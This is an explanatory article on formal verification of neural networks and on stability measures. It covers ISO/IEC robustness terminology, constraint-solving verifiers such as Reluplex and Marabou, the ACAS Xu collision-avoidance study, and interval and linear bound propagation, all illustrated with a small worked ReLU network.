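# Formal verification of neural networks and uncertainty-based measures of stable generalisation

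## What has to be shown, and the terms for it

A neural network is a function that a computer fits to example data. Engineers use neural networks to classify medical images, steer vehicles and predict when a machine will need maintenance. They usually judge a network by its score on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. A good score is evidence of generalisation, which means correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. But the test set is only a sample of possible inputs, so a network with an excellent score can still behave erratically on untested ones.

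Formal verification proves mathematically that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Uncertainty-based measures instead record how much the answers vary when the input changes slightly, when the same computation runs again, or when several networks trained for the same task receive the same input. Large variation serves as a warning.

### Why a test cannot settle the matter

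A test covers finitely many inputs, and a network nearly always has to work on too many to enumerate. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, gives the number of possible 8-bit colour images with n pixels as 256^(3n). For a 32 by 32 image, that number has about 7,400 digits. The same difficulty arises with as few as two inputs. There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, so an engineer could run a one-input network on all of them. With two inputs there are about 4.5 × 10^18 pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 140 years.

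Sampling may not be enough, because outputs at neighbouring inputs do not always resemble each other. The proposal that led to the standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, gives two reasons not to assume that they do. The first is adversarial examples, which are inputs with a very small, specific change that drastically alters the output. The second is that networks do not generalise steadily over their domain of use, so performance on some inputs need not represent performance on others.

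### A network small enough to check by hand

The networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in work on verification is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In matrix notation, a layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x holds the inputs, W the weights and b the biases. Weighted sums are linear and the ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is a linear function on each.

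A network with one input and two ReLUs shows most of what matters:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

Both hidden units have weight 1 on the input, with biases 0 and −0.5, and the output layer subtracts the second unit from the first. When x is negative, both ReLUs are zero and so is the output. Between 0 and 0.5 only the first is active, and N(x) = x. Above 0.5 both are active, and N(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The largest output is therefore 0.5. Suppose an engineer needs to know that the output never exceeds 0.6. This is easy to see from the formula.

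Now suppose that the engineer has only test results, from the 201 inputs −1, −0.99, −0.98 and so on up to 1. Every output is 0.5 or less. The following network, which has three more ReLUs, gives exactly the same 201 results:

M(x) = N(x) + 300 · [ReLU(x − 0.701) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.702) + ReLU(x − 0.703)].

The added terms cancel everywhere except between 0.701 and 0.703, where they form a spike of height 0.3. At x = 0.702 the output is 0.8, above the limit of 0.6. Random testing does not help much either, because M exceeds the limit on only one part in 1,500 of its input range. A thousand inputs drawn uniformly at random miss the fault slightly more than half the time. Training is unlikely to produce this particular M, whose weights someone chose to make the point, but the 201 results do not rule it out.

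### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

A specification is the property to be proved. It consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs for those inputs must meet. If X is the set of inputs that satisfy the first condition and Y is the set of acceptable outputs, the specification is that N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. In the example, X is the interval from −1 to 1 and Y contains all numbers up to 0.6.

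A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. The input 0.702 is a counterexample for M. N has none when the limit is 0.6, but if the engineer lowered the limit to 0.4, the input 0.45 would be one, since N(0.45) = 0.45. A single counterexample proves that a network does not meet its specification, whereas a passed test only shows that one particular input is not a counterexample.

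A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". ISO/IEC list the same three results for formal methods, but call the last one "inconclusive".

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A program that tried the 201 inputs and then declared the limit of 0.6 proved would be unsound, because it would also declare the limit proved for M, where it is false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

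A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete. For example, a verifier that uses rough estimates might correctly prove that N(x) never exceeds 1 but be unable to prove that it stays below 0.6. It then has to return "unknown", even though the output does stay below 0.6. A complete verifier would eventually decide the question, but it may take too long to be practical.

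The guarantee also depends on the choice of X. The limit on N covers the whole range on which the network operates, and ISO/IEC call a guarantee of that scope global. They observe that local properties are more common because they are easier to write down. For example, if a network correctly classifies an image as a car, a local specification can require that every version of the image rotated by up to 5 degrees also receives the label "car". This is local robustness, the stability of the output within a small distance of one given input, and a proof of it for one image does not extend to other images in the test set. The University of York gives the same warning about Marabou, a widely used verifier, whose guarantees cover small regions around individual points. Global specifications are practical where each input has a physical meaning. An engineer can state which distances and speeds may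 occur in a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, but it is much harder to say which combinations of pixel values are photographs.

### Stability, correctness and generalisation

The 2023 standard defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft companion standard on statistical methods, defines it more strictly as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations. Under that definition, someone must specify the perturbations before stability can be assessed. Both definitions compare a network's outputs with one another rather than with the right answer, so a network can be stable without being correct.

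A network can be perfectly stable and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a classifier has to sort pictures into ten equally common classes and always returns "cat". It will be right one time in ten, but because no change to a picture alters its output, a verifier could prove its local robustness around every image.

The small network illustrates the same point about specifications in general. If its task is to copy the input while keeping the result between 0 and 0.5, N is right everywhere. If the task is instead to return half the distance of x from zero, N is right only at x = 0 and x = 1. The proof that N(x) never exceeds 0.6 is valid in both cases because it doesn't depend on the task.

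Generalisation is correctness on inputs outside the training data, usually expressed as the rate at which the network is right on inputs drawn from some distribution. That rate depends on the distribution. The draft standard gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Its intended domain includes recordings with background noise or a poor microphone, but not Austrian German. Recordings of Austrian German are therefore out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they come from a different distribution from the training data. ISO/IEC also count a change in proportions as a difference in distribution. If the intended speakers are half men and half women but the actual speakers are 80% men, the observed performance can change even though every recording is of a familiar kind.

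Proved stability over a region implies that the network is correct throughout it if the network is correct at one point and the correct answer is the same everywhere in the region. The stability proof doesn't establish either condition. According to AZSTAND's *Süni intellekt (Sİ)* (2024), the Azerbaijani edition of the 2023 standard, a developer applying a stability criterion needs prior information about the expected output, from their own knowledge or from a source such as a simulation. The criterion suits domains in which the expected answer is similar from one input to the next, so the standard recommends it for decisions such as classification. For a chaotic system, whose true output changes sharply from one input to the next, stability would suggest that the network is wrong.

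"Robustness" is a looser term for much of this. ISO/IEC define it as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Performance involves correctness, so a proof of stability establishes robustness only when combined with the two facts just given.

### The ISO vocabulary for stable behaviour

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021), the overview that opens the series, sorts assessment methods into three groups. Statistical methods apply mathematical measures to specified datasets and yield reproducible numbers, such as how many defective units a process produces, which an evaluator compares with a target. Formal methods use a sound proof to show that a property holds over a whole domain, for example that a system always operates within its safety bounds. Empirical methods, which include field trials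 and benchmarking, rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement to assess, for example, whether behaviour in a given scenario is satisfactory. ISO/IEC advise evaluators to combine the groups because no single one assesses robustness as a whole. They also note that tests are unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee anything, and that methods that aim at guarantees usually need approximations to handle networks with many inputs and parameters.

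The overview names two goals for formal methods, interpolation stability and maximum stable space. Each corresponds naturally to one of the two forms of stability question that the 2023 standard allows.

A closed question is a yes-or-no question about whether the variation stays under a given threshold. For example, N outputs 0.5 at x = 0.7, and we can ask whether the output changes by at most 0.1 when x moves by up to 0.2 in either direction. The answer is yes, because N is flat from x = 0.5 upwards, so the output does not change at all. A verifier can take a closed question directly as a specification.

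An open-ended question is how far the stable region extends around a starting input x₀. For a tolerance t, the answer is the largest distance r such that |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ t for every permitted x within r of x₀. At x₀ = 0.7 with t = 0.1, r is 0.3, because the output stays at 0.4 or above until x drops below 0.4. At x₀ = 0.25, on the sloping part of the graph, the same tolerance gives r = 0.1. For M at x₀ = 0.7, r is only about 0.0013, because the spike passes 0.6 at that distance.

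The answer to an open question is the maximum stable space, the largest region around an input in which the output stays acceptable. An engineer can estimate it through a series of closed questions. If the output is stable within distance 0.4, it is stable within every smaller distance, so the engineer can test a distance and halve the remaining gap each time. Ten tests locate the limit to about a thousandth of the original gap. An incomplete verifier will return "unknown" for some distances, which leaves the engineer with a distance that is certainly safe, a larger one that certainly is not, and a gap between them. With more than one input, the engineer must also choose the region's shape. The largest sphere around a point and the largest box around it are different regions, and a network may tolerate large changes in one input and hardly any in another.

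Interpolation means estimating values between known data points, so a network has interpolation stability if it behaves stably between the points where its behaviour is known. N has it between the test inputs 0.70 and 0.71, where its output stays at 0.5. M gives the same outputs at those two inputs, but its output swings by 0.3 between them.

ISO/IEC list different tools for the two goals. Those for maximum stable space are solvers, optimisation and abstract interpretation, which computes with whole sets of values at once. For interpolation stability they list uncertainty analysis, which in engineering means tracing how uncertainty in the quantities used in a calculation affects the result. The proposal of the 2023 standard likewise refers to the uncertainty of an interpolator as a metric. The overview's bibliography, reproduced in the Russian edition, GOST R's *Информационные технологии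 (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), includes a 2007 paper by Hess, Roddy and Faller on uncertainty analysis of feedforward networks, directly before the papers on solvers. Its position suggests that ISO/IEC had this kind of analysis in mind, though the order of a list is weak evidence.

Classifying uncertainty analysis as a formal method sets a high standard for it, because proving interpolation stability requires a limit that holds at every point between the data. Many uncertainty measures in machine learning are response-variation metrics, which measure how much answers differ across perturbed inputs, repeated runs or separately trained models. When such a metric comes from a finite sample, it is a statistical method by ISO/IEC's own definitions. Any metric computed from the 201 test outputs alone would have the same value for M and N.

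There are three ways to deal with inputs that were never tested. The first is to state a specification and prove it with a sound verifier, so that no input in the stated set can violate it. The second is to measure how much the outputs vary and distrust the network where they vary widely. The third is to prove a limit on the variation, for instance on the largest difference between two networks' outputs over a stated set of inputs.

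## Proof by solving constraints

A verifier can prove a property for infinitely many inputs by searching every case for a counterexample and finding none. Finding one is also useful, and *Marabou Tutorial*, an introduction for users of the verifier Marabou, describes the aim of verification as ruling out errors or finding hidden ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) compare their verifier with a method that checks a finite grid of points, and argue that theirs can guarantee that "there are no irregularities hiding between the discrete points". The spike in M, which all 201 tests missed, is such an irregularity.

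Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that several published defences withstood existing attacks and then failed against new ones, so an attack that finds no adversarial example may just be weak. Their verifier checked a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the others.

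### From a network to a list of constraints

A verifier tries to prove a property of a neural network by searching for an input that violates it. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) describe the usual form of the query in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*. A precondition P restricts the inputs, and a postcondition Q states the negation of the desired behaviour. The verifier looks for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold, where N is the network. SAT ("satisfiable") means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that none exists, which proves the property.

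For the example network N and the limit of 0.6, write z₁ and z₂ for the sums that enter the two ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ for the values that leave them, and y for the output. The query is:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 0.5
- h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂
- y ≥ 0.6

The last line is the negated property. The exact negation of "never exceeds 0.6" is y > 0.6, but the basic linear methods work with ≥, so the line uses y ≥ 0.6. Ruling this out proves that y is always below 0.6, which is slightly more than the engineer needs.

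Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs, and each ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. Either it is on, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or it is off, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns:

- **Both off.** Then x ≤ 0 and y = 0, which is less than 0.6.
- **First on, second off.** Then x lies between 0 and 0.5 and y = x. An output of 0.6 would need x ≥ 0.6, which contradicts x ≤ 0.5.
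- **Both on.** Then x ≥ 0.5 and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, again less than 0.6.
- **First off, second on.** The first condition requires x ≤ 0 and the second x ≥ 0.5, so no input produces this pattern.

No pattern has a solution, so the query is UNSAT and the limit holds for every x between −1 and 1. If the engineer changes the last line to y ≥ 0.45, the second pattern has solutions, including x = 0.45, the counterexample to a limit of 0.4.

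The same procedure finds the fault in M. Its five ReLUs have 32 on/off patterns, of which 26 are impossible. In the pattern with the first three on and the last two off, x lies between 0.701 and 0.702 and the output is 0.5 + 300(x − 0.701). The output reaches 0.6 at about x = 0.7013, so a solver that tries this pattern returns an input on the spike. The spike's width doesn't matter, because the solver works with the formula for the whole interval.

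A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, which is too many to try one by one. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies the either-or choice at each ReLU as the main obstacle for solvers, since linear programming handles the rest of the network easily. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Practical methods differ mainly in how many patterns they avoid trying.

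### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Companies use such programs for scheduling and planning, so powerful general-purpose solvers already exist. To apply these solvers to a neural network, an engineer has to express each ReLU as linear constraints plus a variable that is either 0 or 1.

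Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues introduce a binary variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and replace h = ReLU(z) with:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

In N, the input of the second ReLU is x − 0.5, so l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining constraint has no effect, because it only restates a bound on z.

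Many ReLUs need no binary variable, because a unit is always on if l ≥ 0 and always off if u ≤ 0. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable, and stable units are common when the input set is small. For example, both ReLUs in N are always on for inputs between 0.6 and 0.8, so the query is purely linear.

Tight bounds also help with the units that remain. A mixed-integer solver starts with an easier, relaxed problem in which a may take any value from 0 to 1. If this problem has no solution, the solver can discard every case it covers. Otherwise it sets individual variables to 0 or 1 and tries again. Looser bounds let the relaxed problem allow more incorrect outputs. At z = 0, the second ReLU of N should output 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 0.375. Some earlier encodings replaced both bounds with a single number, M = max(−l, u). *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural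 Network Verification* (2017) describes this variant as the same encoding with slightly worse bounds. Here M would be 1.5, and the relaxed constraints would allow h up to 0.75 at z = 0.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how the bounds affect verification time on a digit classifier. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image when they computed the bounds only for images within the permitted distance of the original, and 58 seconds when they computed them for all possible images.

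### Reluplex

The use of solvers on neural networks began earlier, with Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). They replaced a network with an abstraction made of linear constraints, built so that a proof of safety for the abstraction also holds for the network. A counterexample to the abstraction, however, may be spurious, meaning that the network behaves correctly on it. They used each spurious counterexample to refine the abstraction and then ran the solver again. Their networks had smooth S-shaped activation functions, and according to Katz and colleagues the method handled at most 20 hidden units.

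Reluplex (from "ReLU" and "simplex") is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas about, for instance, real numbers have a solution. Ordinary SMT solvers treat each ReLU as an either-or formula and may have to try every combination of on and off ReLUs. Katz and colleagues made the ReLU a basic type of constraint and postponed choosing between on and off for as long as possible.

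They started from simplex, the standard method for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value and lower and upper limits for every variable. The equations express some of the variables, called basic, in terms of the others. Simplex can change a non-basic variable directly, and the basic variables then follow from the equations. When a basic variable is outside its limits, simplex swaps it with a non-basic variable that still has room to move, and corrects the value. This swap is called a pivot. If no variable has room to move in the required direction, the constraints have no solution.

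Reluplex adds a second kind of temporary error. The values z and h of a ReLU are separate variables, and during the search h may differ from ReLU(z). One possible run on N, for the query y ≥ 0.45, starts at x = 0, where z₂ = −0.5 and all the other values are 0:

1. The output y is below its lower limit. Reluplex raises it to 0.45, and since y = h₁ − h₂, h₁ rises to 0.45 as well.
2. Now h₁ = 0.45 while z₁ = 0, so the first ReLU is in error. Reluplex repairs it by raising z₁ to 0.45, and x follows because z₁ = x.
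3. This makes z₂ = −0.05. The second ReLU should output 0, and h₂ is already 0, so every constraint holds and Reluplex returns x = 0.45.

The search has found a counterexample without considering any on/off pattern separately.

The query y ≥ 0.6 has no solution, but repairs alone do not show this quickly. The same steps lead to x = 0.6, where z₂ = 0.1 but h₂ = 0. Raising h₂ to 0.1 lowers the output to 0.5. Reluplex can restore the output to 0.6 by raising h₁ to 0.7, but this violates the first ReLU constraint. The next repair moves x to 0.7, which violates the second ReLU constraint again. Repairs continue in this way, raising x to 0.8, 0.9 and then 1.

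To stop such repeated repairs, Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, ReLU on and ReLU off, when the count reaches a threshold. Katz and colleagues found that a threshold of five worked well. In this run, the first ReLU reaches five repairs when x reaches 1. If it is off, the output cannot be positive, so that case fails. If it is on, then y = x − h₂, and since h₂ is at least 0, x must be at least 0.6. That makes z₂ at least 0.1, so the second ReLU must also be on and the output is 0.5. This case fails too, so one split is enough and Reluplex doesn't have to check all four on/off patterns separately.

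The second case needed no further split because the limits on some variables implied tighter limits on others. Reluplex makes such deductions throughout the search. Here these deductions could have avoided the split altogether, because y ≥ 0.6 and h₂ ≥ 0 together imply h₁ ≥ 0.6, which means the first ReLU must be on. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the derived limits determined the rest. When two limits contradict each other, Reluplex works out which split caused the conflict. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex undoes the last three at once.

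Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point numbers, so it allowed some rounding error. They compared it with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, on eight simple queries that all had solutions. With four hours per query, two of the SMT solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three, and Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

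Gurobi failed whenever it had to split cases, but Katz and colleagues had given it an encoding with one very large constant in place of the bounds l and u, so this result is weaker evidence against mixed-integer programming than it seems. Tjeng and colleagues later used tight bounds and reported speeds 100 to 1,000 times those of Reluplex when searching for the smallest change that alters a digit's classification.

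### What Marabou changed

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex program, but it no longer uses Reluplex's repair procedure by default. That procedure may damage one ReLU while repairing another. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement, DeepSoI, which adds up the errors of all the ReLUs and searches for values that bring the total to zero. At x = 0.6 in the run above, with z₂ = 0.1 and h₂ = 0, the total error would be 0.1. DeepSoI also chooses splits by taking the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on this total.

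Reluplex derived its bounds from individual constraints. Each time the search reaches a new case, Marabou also carries bounds through the network layer by layer and uses them to determine whether ReLUs are active or inactive. It supports more than ten types of non-linear function, and users with Gurobi can send it the whole problem in mixed-integer form. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263.

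Marabou can also produce a certificate for an UNSAT result. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but without a certificate, they have to trust a large program when it reports that none exists. The certificate records the tree of splits and gives, for each final case, a combination of the equations that contradicts the limits. In the example with both ReLUs on, combining y = h₁ − h₂ with h₁ = x and h₂ = x − 0.5 gives y = 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6. A separate, simpler program can check each step. The certificates do not yet work with some of Marabou's features, including its parallel mode.

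### The ACAS Xu study

The first large test of Reluplex was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu uses the positions and movements of the aircraft and a nearby intruder to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Developers originally stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would not fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes.

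There were 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and took five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. The five outputs were scores for the advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score was the best. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

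Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The times are totals over the networks, converted from seconds.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 |
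| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
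| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The recorded times add up to about ten days. Much of the difference in time between properties comes from the size of the input set. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles, and took about 11 minutes per network. Property 7 covers nearly all distances, angles and speeds, and Reluplex did not finish checking it. Even the hard queries required far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases. Property 1 required about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47.

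The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault in the network. For an intruder at a large vertical separation, the network's advice was neither "clear of conflict" nor a continued "weak left", and it differed from the original table. Reluplex confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five input points of one network. At the first point, Reluplex took about ten minutes to prove that changing each input value by up to 0.025 never alters the advisory, and 24 seconds to find a change of up to 0.05 that does. The stable region around that point therefore ends somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. At the fifth point, proving that the advisory stays the same took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

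Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, still lists ACAS Xu among the field's benchmarks, though with 13,000 parameters it is now one of the smallest. Certificates came after the original proofs, and Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced them for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries.

ACAS Xu suited proof for reasons besides the size of its networks. Its five inputs are physical quantities, so an expert can translate "the intruder is straight ahead and approaching" into ranges of distance, angle and speed. Such translation is as difficult for language as for images, according to Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. The conditions on ACAS Xu's output are linear comparisons between scores. When a network broke a rule, the developers could also look up what it should have recommended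 in the old table.

The properties still needed revision. 35 of 36 networks violated Property 2, which had seemed reasonable to the experts when they wrote it. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Experts later judged this behaviour acceptable. Each property also covers only one advisory at a time. Whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision depends on how both aircraft move afterwards, and Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

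## Proof by bounding the outputs

A solver searches for an input that violates the property. A verifier can instead compute a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce, and check whether that set lies within the acceptable outputs. The set is usually larger than necessary, because computing the exact set would be as hard as answering the original query. The extra values don't invalidate a proof. For example, if the computed set is the interval from −3 to 0.6, then N never exceeds 0.6, even if N never outputs −3.

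We learn much less from a failed attempt. If the computed set runs up to 1, the values between 0.6 and 1 could be real outputs or part of the excess, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

Singh and colleagues treat these methods as forms of abstract interpretation. A verifier represents an infinite set of values with a simple shape, such as a box, and passes the shape through the network one operation at a time. Each step must return a shape that contains every possible result of the operation. Complicated shapes fit the real outputs more closely but take more computation. Shapes that work well for ordinary programs work poorly for networks, because networks have very many non-linear steps and usually no loops.

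### Interval bounds

The simplest shape is a box, which consists of a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Interval bound propagation computes these limits layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u. Write W⁺ for the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. Then:

- lower limit of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
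- upper limit of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Multiplying by a positive weight keeps the lower and upper limits in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0).

For the example network N, with x between −1 and 1, the steps are:

1. z₁ = x lies between −1 and 1, and z₂ = x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5.
2. h₁ = ReLU(z₁) lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ = ReLU(z₂) lies between 0 and 0.5.
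3. y = h₁ − h₂ is at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The upper limit of 1 is above 0.6, so the verifier returns "unknown". The limit is too high because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, which no input produces together. The first occurs only at x = 1, and the second only when x is 0.5 or less. For M, the network with the spike, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 180, so the verifier returns "unknown" again, although N meets the required limit of 0.6 and M does not.

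Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an even simpler example. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Adding these intervals gives bounds of −4 and 4 for the sum of the two expressions. But that sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

Such errors compound with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced more precise bounds with intervals in some hidden layers of networks that classify handwritten digits. The lower limits on the outputs moved by at most 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by as much as 792 in a network with six. Limits that loose are still sound, but they are unlikely to prove anything.

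### Linear bounds

To avoid combining values that belong to different inputs, a verifier can bound the output by a linear function of x. This is the approach of CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019). A weighted sum is already linear, and so is a stable ReLU. Only the unstable ReLUs need treatment, those whose input z has a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above it. Over that range, the ReLU lies between two straight lines:

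αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The verifier works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit on y, it replaces each hidden unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. It then expresses the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats the replacement until only x remains. For N:

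1. The output is y = h₁ − h₂, so h₁ needs its upper line and h₂ its lower line.
2. For h₁, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ 0.5(z₁ + 1).
3. For h₂, the lower line is h₂ ≥ αz₂.
4. Together, y ≤ 0.5(z₁ + 1) − αz₂.
5. Since z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 0.5, this becomes y ≤ (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.
6. A linear function is largest at one end of the range, so for x between −1 and 1 the limit is |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + 0.5α.

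The general method has the same structure. Let f be a network with one output and L layers, let W(i) be the weights of layer i, and let A(i) hold the coefficients that connect the output to the hidden units of layer i. For a lower limit on f, the verifier starts with A(L − 1) = W(L) and computes

A(i − 1) = A(i) · D(i) · W(i)

for each layer back to the input. D(i) is a diagonal matrix with one entry per unit. The entry is 1 if the unit is always on and 0 if it is always off. For an unstable unit it is α where the coefficient in A(i) is positive or zero, and u/(u − l) where the coefficient is negative. The biases and the constant parts of the upper lines add up to a number c. The result is f(x) ≥ a·x + c, where a is the last set of coefficients, A(0). If every input may differ from a given point x₀ by up to ε, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

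a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|) + c.

An upper limit on f follows from a lower limit on −f.

The lines require limits l and u for every hidden unit. In N these follow directly from the range of x. In a deeper network, the verifier treats each hidden unit as the output and runs the backward calculation from there. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

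### Choosing the slopes

The limit on N depends heavily on the slope α of the lower line for h₂.

| Slope α | Upper limit on y | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Leaves the smallest area between the two lines |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | Makes the lower line parallel to the upper line |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Gives the lowest limit on y |
| 1 | 1.5 | None here, though it is the best slope for some units |

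Several early methods used parallel lines. CROWN and DeepPoly can set the slope separately for each unit, for example by the area rule. On N, the area rule does no better than intervals, because the smallest area around one ReLU does not always give the best limit on the output.

α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and searches for the values that give the best final limit:

best lower limit on f = max over all slopes 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of (min over x of a·x + c), where a and c depend on the slopes.

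The verifier uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes each slope in the direction that improves the limit. For N, the limit is 1 − 0.5α when α is below 0.5 and 1.5α otherwise, so a search that starts from 0 moves towards 0.5. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop the search at any time and remain sound.

The slopes also affect the limits on the hidden units, and each hidden unit can have its own set of slopes for computing its limits. With L layers of d units, the number of adjustable slopes then grows in proportion to L²d². *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to order L²d by sharing slopes among the units of a layer.

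### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of lines can lower the limit on N below 0.75, which is still above 0.6. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest convex set that contains the graph is a triangle with sides h = 0, h = z and the upper line. (A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) The mixed-integer encoding yields the same triangle when its binary variable may take any value from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5, the two triangles allow h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.75. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex set must also allow these values, although h₁ is actually 0.5 at x = 0.5.

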